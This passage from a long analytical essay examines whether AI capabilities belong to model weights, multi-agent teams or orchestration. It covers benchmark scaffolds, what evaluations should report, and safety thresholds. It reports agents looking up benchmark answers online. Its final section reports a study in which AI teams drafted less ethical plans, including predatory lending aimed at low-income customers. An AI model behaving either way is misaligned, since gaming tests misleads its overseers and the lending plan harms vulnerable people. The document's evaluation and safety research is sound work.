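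- Regroup: it stays the same when we divide the parts differently and put them back together.
- No interaction: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

The mass of a pile of stones meets all four. Volume doesn't always, since half a litre of water mixed with half a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than a litre.

The conditions distinguish best-of-n from a team with a shared record. The relevant property is the chance of success for best-of-n, assuming a perfect verifier and attempts that each succeed 5% of the time, and the typical score for the team.

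| | Best-of-n | Team with a shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Met: any attempt can replace any other | Not met once work is under way: a fresh copy lacks whatever the old member hadn't written down |
| Resize | Met: the chance rises smoothly, from 23% for five attempts to 40% for ten | Not met: Wang and colleagues' average scores fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 |
| Regroup | Met: the best of two batches of five is the best of all ten | Not met: ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks tested |
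| No interaction | Met: no attempt affects another | Not met: members build on one another's results |

Best-of-n may seem to break the last condition, because ten attempts with a 5% chance each succeed 40% of the time and not 50%. But this is only because more than one attempt sometimes succeeds. If P is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, and p is the chance for each attempt, then

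ln(1 − P) = n · ln(1 − p)

so every attempt adds the same amount to the logarithm of the chance of failure, just as every stone adds its mass to the pile.

How well a fresh copy can replace a member of the team depends on the quality of the team's record. If the members wrote down everything useful, a fresh copy could read the record and take over. Better records would make the members more interchangeable, even though they would still interact.

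The test shows that a team's ability can depend on its organisation, but it is very easy to fail. Suppose nine copies vote on an answer, and the wrong answer wins by five votes to four. If we divide the copies into three groups of three, with two right copies in each of the first two groups, the right answer wins two groups out of three. A plain vote therefore fails the regrouping condition, though few people would say that the vote counter thinks. Wimsatt thought that very few properties apart from conserved quantities such as mass meet all four conditions.

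### Does organisation amount to thinking?

Theiner and colleagues argue that anyone who rules out group cognition in advance has to explain why thinking can occur at only one level of organisation. Kirk Ludwig, who rejects group agents, accepts that a group could in principle think, but his *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that the examples don't show that any existing group does.

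His main target is the parity principle applied to groups, which says that a group is thinking if it does something we would count as thinking in one head. If "does something" only means that the group gives the same answer to the same question, the principle is false, because how a system gets its answer matters. If it means that the group goes through the same steps, we already have to know whether those steps amount to thinking, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help.

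Ludwig also denies that solving a problem beyond any member's reach is enough to make a group a thinker. Suppose someone works on a problem for a lifetime, a second person continues it after the first one's death, and a third finishes it. None of them could have solved it alone, but they never existed at the same time, and each part of the thinking took place in one person's head. A scaffold that keeps replacing its lead agent works much like this, and on Ludwig's view the files that connect one lead to the next don't create another thinker.

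Goldstone and Theiner (2017) look for mechanisms that work the same way within and between people in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*. One is the gradual accumulation of evidence until one option is far enough ahead. MAKER works this way when it votes on each move in the Towers of Hanoi, stopping when one answer is k votes ahead. Psychologists use a continuous version of this process to explain how quickly and accurately individuals decide.

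This is a closer match than producing the same answer, and it could help predict how a group will behave. But it doesn't fully answer Ludwig, because a machine that tosses a biased coin until heads or tails leads by three follows the same formula without thinking about anything.

### Is intelligence social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go much further and argue that intelligence has always come from social organisation. They expect more powerful AI to come more from richer societies of agents and people than from a single enormous mind. In their view, each earlier leap in intelligence produced a new kind of social unit. Language let people build on knowledge without each having to rediscover it, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond the lives of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who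 kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and they call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was".

Their evidence from AI is about single models. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others had found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct one another. The researchers call this a "society of thought". Training that rewarded only correct answers increased this behaviour, and the models reasoned better when the researchers deliberately encouraged it. This is good evidence that arguing with oneself improves reasoning.

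It is much weaker evidence that groups have abilities of their own. "Intelligence is social" can mean that people and models learn most of what they know from others, or that they reason better through discussion. Both can be true while every ability belongs to an individual. The argument Evans and colleagues make also requires the group itself to be intelligent, and they support this mainly with comparisons to scribes, companies and states. Ludwig could accept that the scribe's institution achieved things the scribe couldn't, and explain this by what many people contributed.

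Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and combine the results, as many of today's teams do. But that doesn't settle whether a team can do more than one agent with the same budget, and experimental results are mixed. The finding about inner debate is slight evidence against the need for a team, because a single instance can supply several points of view. Evans and colleagues could reply that such an instance is already a group. In that case, one copy and fifty copies are both societies, and calling an ability social doesn't help decide which of them has it.

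## Does the capability belong to the weights, the collective or the orchestration?

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, meaning a property that consists in how a thing would respond under certain conditions. Capabilities look like dispositions too, since a model that can prove a theorem has that ability even when nobody asks it to use it. When many copies show a capability together, it is hard to separate what has the disposition from the conditions that only bring it out.

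### Stimulus conditions, masks and changed locks

On the simplest analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in some way to a stimulus if it would respond that way whenever it was given the stimulus. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a model's capability has the same form, with "trying" as the stimulus. The analysis leaves open how much the stimulus may include. For a set of weights, it could be one prompt and one sample, or it could include fifty copies and a verifier. A scaffold can also have dispositions. Huang and Yang's pipeline is disposed to produce Olympiad proofs, and its stimulus includes a strong enough model.

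Something can block a disposition without removing it, and philosophers call the obstacle a mask or an antidote. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) discusses a pile of uranium that is above critical mass but has a safety mechanism that pushes boron rods into it when radioactivity rises. The rods absorb the radiation and prevent a chain reaction, but the uranium hasn't changed, so it is still disposed to react. The public safeguards on Claude Fable 5 work like the rods when they hand a task to an older model, because they lower the score without altering the weights. A scaffold's disposition can also be masked. The shared log in Park and colleagues' teams raised scores, but not when each agent had too few tokens to discover anything worth sharing.

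Test conditions can also create a capability that wasn't there before. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) retells C. B. Martin's example of a dead wire that becomes live as soon as someone connects it to a battery. The wire conducts electricity in every test, although it had no disposition to do so beforehand. Similarly, a prompt that contains the solution lets a model succeed at a task it couldn't do before, so an evaluator can't assume that every condition that leads to success only reveals an existing capability.

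Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can lose them without itself changing. One of her examples is a key's power to open a certain door, which the key loses if a locksmith changes the lock. Similarly, a model trained to use one set of tools may fail in a scaffold that offers different ones, and a pipeline that produces sound proofs with one model may produce nonsense with another.

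In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Seungbae Park (2017) replies that the key never lost its disposition. It would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, because of its shape and solidity, which don't depend on the lock. He thinks that, for the same reason, a city remains vulnerable to bombs after its government builds a perfect air defence.

Without a limit on which changes to the surroundings count, this reply implies that every key can open every door, because any key would open any door if a locksmith fitted a matching lock. Seungbae Park needs such a limit, and so does anyone who credits a model with whatever it would do in the right scaffold.

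### The case for the weights

One argument for crediting the weights is that orchestration only removes obstacles that keep a capability from showing and supplies ordinary favourable conditions. On this view, Huang and Yang's loop only let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason past the token limit of a single call, and the weights produced every step of every proof.

*Unfinkable dispositions* defines ideal conditions in a way that could supply the missing limit. A thing is under ideal conditions if nothing outside it blocks or alters its disposition and the actual laws of nature apply. These conditions only take things away, so they allow lifting a token cap but not adding fifty copies and a perfect verifier. But the paper's author admits that the definition isn't a satisfying analysis, because it comes close to saying that a thing has a disposition if it shows that disposition when nothing stops it. The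 definition also fits weights badly, since they do nothing until someone adds software to run them.

### The case for the collective

Two things can be disposed to respond to each other with a single joint response, a point David Lewis credits to Martin in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). When salt dissolves in water, for example, the dissolving is a joint response of the salt and the water. Similarly, when one AI instance publishes a finding and another builds on it, the improved result is the joint response of both.

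Barack and Jaegle give a test for finding the thing that has a disposition:

1. No smaller part of the system has the disposition.
2. The whole system has it.
3. Some change to the system would block it, but the unchanged system shows it.

Their example is a battery, a wire and a bulb socket, which together light a bulb screwed into the socket. The battery alone only produces current, the wire only conducts it and the socket only passes it on, and no two of the three will light the bulb. So the disposition to light bulbs belongs to all three together.

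Wang and colleagues' graphics-chip teams come close to passing the test. An average team of ten wrote a faster program than the best of 100 separate agents, and removing the shared forum would block the gain. But a team of nine would probably do nearly as well, so a smaller part of the system has the disposition too.

Best-of-n fails the first condition more clearly. If each attempt at Naskręcki's problem succeeds one time in 11, 50 copies with a perfect verifier solve it 99% of the time, but 49 copies do almost as well. It takes 32 copies to succeed 95% of the time and 11 to succeed 65% of the time, so which group has the capability depends on the threshold the evaluator picks. The battery doesn't have this problem, because removing any part stops the circuit from working.

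### The case for the orchestration

When experimenters hold the weights and the number of instances fixed and change only how the instances are organized, the result often changes a great deal. Wang and colleagues' agents did better with a shared forum than under a manager. GPT-4.1 mini made more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi without an error when each instance made one move, while much stronger models failed when they had to write out all the moves themselves.

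Researchers can also keep the design the same and change the models. Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five problems with each of three models from different companies, although the models' best-of-32 scores had differed widely. From these results alone, one would look for the explanation in the pipeline, which all three systems shared.

The argument shows less than it seems to, because removing the weights would also remove the gain. The pipeline would prove nothing with a model that writes random text. If removing a part removes the gain, that part was necessary, but a working system usually has several necessary parts.

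### How much can selection add?

Crediting the weights with everything they produce under some scaffold goes wrong when the scaffold selects among their outputs. If Harding and Sharadin's program, which picks every token at random, has a proof checker that never errs and unlimited attempts, it will eventually and reliably write a proof of any provable theorem. The system even passes Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, because the checker accepts different proofs for different theorems, although the program's own output doesn't depend on the theorem.

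Suppose the only acceptable proof is 200 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The chance of writing it at random is 1 in 50,000^200, or about 1 in 10^940. In bits, which count how many times one would have to halve a probability of 1 to get there, that is

200 · log₂(50,000) ≈ 3,120 bits

Choosing among n attempts can contribute only a few of these. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is at most n · p, whether or not the attempts are independent. The chosen attempt can't be right more often than that, so

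log₂(P_selected / p) ≤ log₂(n)

Picking the best of 1,024 attempts therefore adds at most 10 bits, and picking the best of a million adds about 20. The random generator would still be about 3,100 bits short.

This gives a rough way to divide the credit between the weights and the verifier. At one success in eleven, the verifier has to add about 3.5 bits, and the weights account for the rest. For a task that o3-preview solved in 0.3% of samples, the verifier would have to add 8.4 bits. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* uses cut-offs of 0.1% to 1%, which means an evaluator stops crediting the model once selection has to supply more than about 7 to 10 bits. Any such cut-off is a choice, and bits measure how unlikely a success was, not how difficult or valuable it was.

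A vote without an outside verifier adds no information about the right answer. The software only counts the samples, and any information they contain about the answer came from the weights and the prompt. The score can still rise, because a large vote shows which answer the weights favour much more reliably than a single sample does. A judge that runs on the same weights also adds no outside information. In Huang and Yang's pipeline, all the information about whether a proof was sound came from the model, which supports attributing the capability to the weights. A test suite, a proof checker or a game that announces when a level is cleared does add information from outside.

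The limit of 10 bits applies to a single choice among finished attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time. A complete run succeeds about once in ten billion tries, and the chance that at least one of 1,024 runs succeeds is about one in ten million. If a verifier checks every step and only correct results are carried forward, 1,024 attempts per step make success almost certain, with no more step attempts in total. Selection can then contribute up to 10 bits at each step. An orchestration that carries verified progress forward can contribute far more than one that picks a winner at the end, so more of the capability should be credited to it.

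### A substitution test on BrowseComp

An experimenter can try to measure how much the weights and the orchestration each matter by swapping them separately. Anthropic's published scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, allow a rough version of this comparison. Anthropic reports 84.3% for a single Opus 4.8 agent and 88.5% for its best team. The corresponding scores for the newer Mythos 5 are 88.0% and 93.3%.

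| | One agent | Best team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 points |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 3.7 points | 4.8 points | 1.1 points more with the newer model |

Moving from the weakest configuration to the strongest adds 9.0 points. Changing only the model adds 3.7, changing only the orchestration adds 4.2, and the remaining 1.1 is the interaction, which appears only when both change.

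The interaction is too small to trust. Its standard error is about 1.8 points if each score comes from one pass through the 1,266 problems and the four scores vary independently. Its size also depends on the scale used to measure it. Opus 4.8's team made 27% fewer errors than the single agent, and Mythos 5's team made 44% fewer. If the Mythos team had also made 27% fewer, it would have scored 91.2%, so the interaction is 2.1 points on this scale.

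The two teams also had different designs. Opus 4.8 did best with a lead that waited for its workers. Mythos 5 did best with a lead that kept working while its workers ran and could start any number of them. Among teams of equals with a coordinator, five Opus agents scored 1.1 points higher than one Opus agent, and ten Mythos agents scored 4.2 points higher than one Mythos agent. Some of that difference may come from team size. Picking the best of several designs for each model also slightly inflates both team scores.

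Budgets also differed. Single agents had a limit of 10 million tokens, while neither of the best teams had a limit on its total. Results on ProgramBench show how much this can matter. Mythos 5's team of five finished 7.9 points ahead of a single agent, but each agent could use up to one million tokens, so the team had five times the budget. Opus 4.8 gained nine points working alone, from 79% to 88%, when Anthropic let it run for five episodes of up to a million tokens each instead of one.

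Anthropic could remove these problems by running both models under the same designs and budgets. The table would still measure each part only against the alternative chosen for comparison. Mythos 5 adds 3.7 points over Opus 4.8, but it would account for the whole score if the alternative were a model with random weights. The single agent already has a scaffold with web search, code execution and automatic summaries, so the "gain from the team" omits most of the scaffold's contribution.

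No amount of data would show how to divide the interaction between its causes either. If a farmer makes a square field both wider and longer, the field gains a corner that neither change would have added alone. Measuring that corner precisely gives no reason to assign it to the width or to the length.

### When training teaches cooperation

So far the weights have stayed fixed while people designed the teamwork. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small open models to cooperate. Each team has four instances of one model, with no leader or roles. Each instance works on its own copy of the task and has tools for sending and reading messages, but it can't see the others' reasoning.

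The whole team gets a single reward:

R = S · (1 − 0.25 · tokens used / tokens allowed)

S is 1 if at least one member gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its tokens gets a reward of 0.875, and a team that fails gets nothing. Eight teams try each problem. When a team does better than average, training raises the probability of everything its members wrote, including their messages. An agent can therefore be rewarded for helping a teammate find the answer.

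In one task, each of four team members receives a private number, written in words, and one of them has to submit all the numbers in ascending order. Sorting the numbers is easy, but no member can do it without hearing from the other three. After training, teams succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams that learned by imitating successful teams.

Teams whose members earned a reward only for their own correct answers reached 13%. An agent that sends its number helps only the others, so these agents learned to wait for their teammates to go first, and many ended up never sending anything. With the shared reward, agents learned to announce their number once, before reading their messages.

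The task gets harder as the team grows. If each message gets through and is recorded correctly with probability q, a given member has everything it needs with probability q^(N−1). At q = 0.9 that is 73% for four agents, 48% for eight and 21% for sixteen, whereas best-of-n only improves with more agents. Teams of eight using the same weights, without further training, still succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitators, which almost never succeeded at that size. At sixteen, every method did badly.

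The second task was to find the exit from a maze of 391 rooms, which any agent might do alone. The baseline was best-of-n with a model trained alone on the task, using the same number of training runs and the same tokens per agent. Teams of six beat it by about seven points, but the advantage of teams of four was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agents that could communicate searched different branches, and the number of rooms they entered in common was nearly half that of teams without messages. Individual rewards worked about as well here, since an agent that hears which branches are empty is more likely to find the exit itself.

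These experiments strengthen the case for the weights. The sorting teams ran on the same software under every training method, and changing the weights raised success from 13% to 93%. The experiments strengthen the case for the collective equally, because an instance working alone has nobody to send its number to. In Lewis's terms, training gave the weights both halves of a pair of dispositions, so each copy has the half that another copy needs.

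Designers still did part of the work. They chose the shared reward and included an example of a broadcast in the prompt for the sorting task. The maze teams first learned from scripted demonstrations in which explorers claimed branches and reported dead ends. Without the demonstrations, a team of four agents had no significant advantage over four separate agents. Jha and colleagues did only one training run per condition, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on two simple tasks, so the results are little guide to how much frontier models would gain.

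They also didn't switch messaging on or off after training. The teams without messages had trained without them. A cleaner test would turn messaging off for the cooperative weights and on for weights that had learned alone.

According to Jha and colleagues, the agent swarm of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has a trained lead that sends out parallel workers, while the workers stay fixed. In Avalon-M1, a model with 120 billion parameters, a "CEO" agent and the specialists it hires are trained together. A single agent that reasoned for longer, using the same number of tokens, recovered about three fifths of Avalon-M1's gain, so at most about two fifths could come from the organisation.

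Training of this kind also makes Noam Brown's estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof harder to interpret. If a model has learned in training how to divide up a search, an estimate that attributes most of the result to the model may already include its ability to coordinate with other instances.

### Ascribing the capability to a configuration

Barack and Jaegle would reject the choice between the weights and everything around them. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that it belongs to an "agent-in-context", which may include tools, language and other agents. Their main reason is that performance drops sharply when an agent leaves the context it is adapted to. If they are right, intelligence is tied to particular tasks and contexts, and agents can't all be compared on a single scale.

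For AI systems, this suggests that any claim about what a set of weights can do should specify a scaffold and a budget. If the true success rate is one in eleven per attempt, "GPT-5.4 can solve Naskręcki's problem" would become "GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort, with 32 independent attempts and a perfect verifier, solves Naskręcki's problem about 95% of the time". It is also true that the model usually fails on a single attempt, and the two claims no longer conflict.

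Seungbae Park's argument about the key applies to this view. Worse performance in a new context could mean that the context masks an ability, just as the boron rods mask the uranium's disposition. Barack and Jaegle reply that a system can't block its own disposition, so if the supposed owner fails in the right circumstances, either it isn't the owner or the disposition doesn't exist. Their reply settles a case only once we know where the system ends. In their example, the socket is part of the system and the bulb is part of the stimulus. Someone who credits the battery could count the socket as part of the stimulus too, and say that a battery lights bulbs when connected to a wire and a socket.

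A critic could add that the relational answer describes capabilities without explaining them. If o3-preview's two scores on ARC-AGI-1 belong only to the two configurations, nothing connects the scores, yet we expect a connection because both runs used the same weights. Evaluators also learn something useful from the difference between two models given the same tools and budget, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no common scale exists.

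A defender can accept much of this by making claims about many configurations at once. Some sets of weights solve a problem in nearly any ordinary scaffold, in one or two attempts. Others solve it only in one carefully built team, or only after a verifier has rejected a million attempts. All of these claims are relative to configurations, but the first is very close to what people mean when they say a model can do something.

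## What should evaluations report and safety thresholds cover?

If a capability belongs to a configuration, a score means little unless readers know which configuration produced it. In September 2026, for example, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

### One model on two scaffolds

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how many actions a model needs to complete the games, relative to a human baseline. The scaffold calls the model again for every action, so it also determines what earlier reasoning the model can access.

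ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference between the Standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter. With the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction.

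| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Standard | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Score, Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Cost, Standard | $49,791 | $38,166 | $48,090 | $40,705 | $37,317 | $26,098 |
| Cost, Provider Adapter | $23,457 | $21,298 | $19,285 | $18,817 | $18,147 | $17,332 |

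Reasoning effort affects scores a lot on the Standard scaffold but hardly at all on the Provider Adapter, where every score is close to the maximum. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than at max effort on the Standard scaffold. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Counting only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens.

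On the Standard scaffold, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the table can't show whether this is a real effect or chance.

ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

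The same interface doesn't affect every model equally, though. A model that learned in training to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more performance when the scaffold discards that reasoning. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters.

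When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol cleared all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The weights were the same in both tests, so the gain came from the scaffold. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and didn't report a separate score for each setting, so outsiders can't tell how much each setting contributed.

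The result also led to a misleading comparison. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. ARC Prize had verified the Opus 5 score with its own scaffold on semi-private games, whereas OpenAI used a different scaffold on public games. After Astra's release, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different scaffolds. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. On the Standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

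François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, suggested a rule for which scaffolds are fair. According to the newsletter MINT Research, he rejected scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can switch on, and The Decoder quotes him as adding "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The same rule could apply to teams. Park and colleagues' shared log would probably pass, since it contains nothing about any particular game. MAKER's prompts would fail because they include the strategy for the Towers of Hanoi.

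### What belongs beside a score

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to make such comparisons routine. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks with standard software, totaling 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000, and recorded the scaffold, tokens and cost. Several entries in the table below come from problems they encountered.

| What to report | One reason |
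|---|---|
| Model version | Companies sometimes change the weights behind a model's name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found |
| Scaffold, including tools | Astra's best scores on two scaffolds differ by 37 points |
| Reasoning effort | On the Standard scaffold, effort moved Astra's score between 17.5% and 62.7% |
| Number of samples | Every extra attempt adds a chance of success, even though the model is no better |
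| Selection rule | A vote and a perfect verifier can get different scores from the same samples |
| Verifier | Graders make mistakes, and correcting them can change a score by many points |
| Tokens | Token counts don't change when a company changes its prices |
| Time | Without it, readers can't tell whether a larger group only got the result sooner |
| Cost | It shows who could afford to do the same |
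| Human steering | People who pass ideas between groups of agents, as OpenAI's staff did in the Navier–Stokes run, deserve part of the credit |

Models can rank differently by token use than by dollar cost. Kapoor and colleagues looked for models that no other model beat using the same number of tokens or fewer, and did the same for cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of these models on three of eight benchmarks by tokens, but on only one by cost.

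An effort label also gives limited information. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, but for the Anthropic models, "high" meant a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, far below the budgets of 2026. A report should therefore give the number of reasoning tokens as well as the label.

The leaderboard's results on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, show why both the scaffold and the verifier belong on the list. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than with the researchers' previous one. It scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. The researchers then declared the benchmark solved, according to Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard's website.

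Even a verifier that grades every answer correctly doesn't check how the agent got it. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read the logs and found eight cases in which agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that one scaffold contained examples from the test, and discarded its results after paying for the runs. Publishing the logs lets other people look for such problems.

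### How current practice compares

ARC Prize covers most of the list. It publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limits, declares any tools and calculates cost from retail prices. For ARC-AGI-3 it also posts replays of every game. When it leaves out an effort level, it promises to explain why. Its main weakness is that it relies on a single run, which doesn't show how much a score would vary. Each of Astra's twelve runs also cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy allows for one run.

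The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports the scaffold, model, effort level and cost for each result, and provides complete logs, encrypted to keep them out of training data. It does not report run times, because hundreds of parallel runs hit the providers' rate limits and the resulting delays would not reflect ordinary use. Calculated times, like those Anthropic published for its teams, would avoid this problem. The Princeton team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring agents' reliability.

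METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, reports details that leaderboards leave out. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the versions of the model it received, including one without the usual safeguards, and says it could read the model's raw reasoning. It also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR warns that its estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on its own judgement calls. This warning is useful because two careful evaluators could get different numbers from the same runs.

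An evaluation of a team should also report the number of instances, what each could read, and the token limits for each agent and for the whole team. In Anthropic's BrowseComp tests, for example, the best teams' lead could come partly from their unlimited token budgets.

### What safety thresholds cover

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks and usually define them for a model. If capabilities belong to configurations, that definition is incomplete until the developer says how it will run the model.

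The main documents of 2025 address part of this problem by asking for strong elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance during testing. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to test models at their strongest settings, with very few refusals and the best scaffolds available. Google DeepMind's framework also called for suitable scaffolding, so that the tests would cover systems people were likely to build with the model.

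The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, is more specific about run-time resources. Signatories commit to adapting the inference budget, scaffolding and tools in their tests to at least match what relevant attackers could do and how the signatories expect customers to use the model.

The code's list of things that can make a model riskier also includes the ability to run in parallel, access to other AI systems and a tendency to collude with them. But the assessment is still of the model, not the group. Under the company frameworks, a team of copies could count as a scaffold, so a thorough evaluator would test such a team. None of these documents specifies a number of attempts, tokens or agents.

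#### How many failures are reassuring?

The number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task 1% of the time. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no successes 90% of the time and may conclude that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes 500 attempts and can recognise a success will succeed 99% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding. A single attempt may then succeed with probability p no greater than

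p = 1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.105%

and the number of failures in a row needed to show this is

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2,840

So the evaluator has to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. That is too expensive for long tasks, and evaluators will have to extrapolate from a curve of scores at smaller budgets, as AISI does.

The attacker also needs a way to tell whether an attempt worked. Someone who breaks into a computer system usually knows at once, while someone following bad instructions for a slow physical process may not find out for weeks. Extra attempts therefore matter most where feedback is quick, and an evaluator with a limited budget should focus on those tasks.

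Thresholds also need a rule for when to test again. Opus 4.5 went from failing much of CORE-Bench to solving it when the scaffold changed, without any new training. A developer that tests only when the weights change would have missed this improvement.

### Ord on rules about training compute

Some rules depend on the amount of computing used in training rather than on test results. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Toby Ord argues in his article "Inference scaling reshapes AI governance" that growth in run-time computing undermines such rules.

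In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compares training to sending an employee to school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time for the job. Either can improve the work. He estimates that a developer can replace a tenfold increase in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) with about ten times as much computing on every use.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the limit, and a customer runs it with 100 times the usual inference budget. At Ord's exchange rate, it would perform like a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the limit, yet the rule would never apply to it. The exchange rate is only a rough average, though, and performance on many tasks stops improving long before the inference budget has grown a hundredfold.

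One reply is that ability gained this way is expensive. Ord estimates that each full GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, so getting from GPT-4 to the level of a GPT-6 by inference alone would multiply the cost of every use by 10,000, for example from $1 an hour to $10,000. Few people could afford such a system, and nobody could run a large number of copies, so researchers could study it years before it became common. Ord agrees that this is a benefit but expects prices to fall, so a high price only delays the problem.

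Training still affects how much a model can achieve with more inference, since newer models gained more than older ones from a larger token budget in AISI's tests. A limit on training compute may therefore still identify many of the models for which large budgets are most worrying, though it works better as a first filter than as a measure of ability. The AI Act allows for this by letting the European Commission also designate models below the limit, taking into account factors such as their autonomy, scalability and the tools they can use.

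Neither kind of rule controls how much inference people use afterwards. A company that runs its own model can cap a customer's usage or watch for thousands of coordinated instances. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run as many copies as their computers can handle, so the tests before release have to allow for much larger groups of instances.

### When a team follows the rules less well

Groups can differ from their members in more than ability. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents running the same model, using 12 tasks they designed so that the most profitable solution conflicts with ethical rules. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or the training programme MATS.

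Ten of the tasks asked for a consulting proposal, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits from loans. The researchers based them on cases where US federal agencies took action against companies. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who sent one another emails. The single agent got the same list of roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its proposal. A language model then rated each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

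The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The second decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
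|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics in all three settings. In the bank example, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team planned a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

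Refusals like this one earned single agents perfect ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap between single agents and teams remained when the researchers excluded the refusals. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. The crowdworkers were not ethics experts, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the language model's (0.57).

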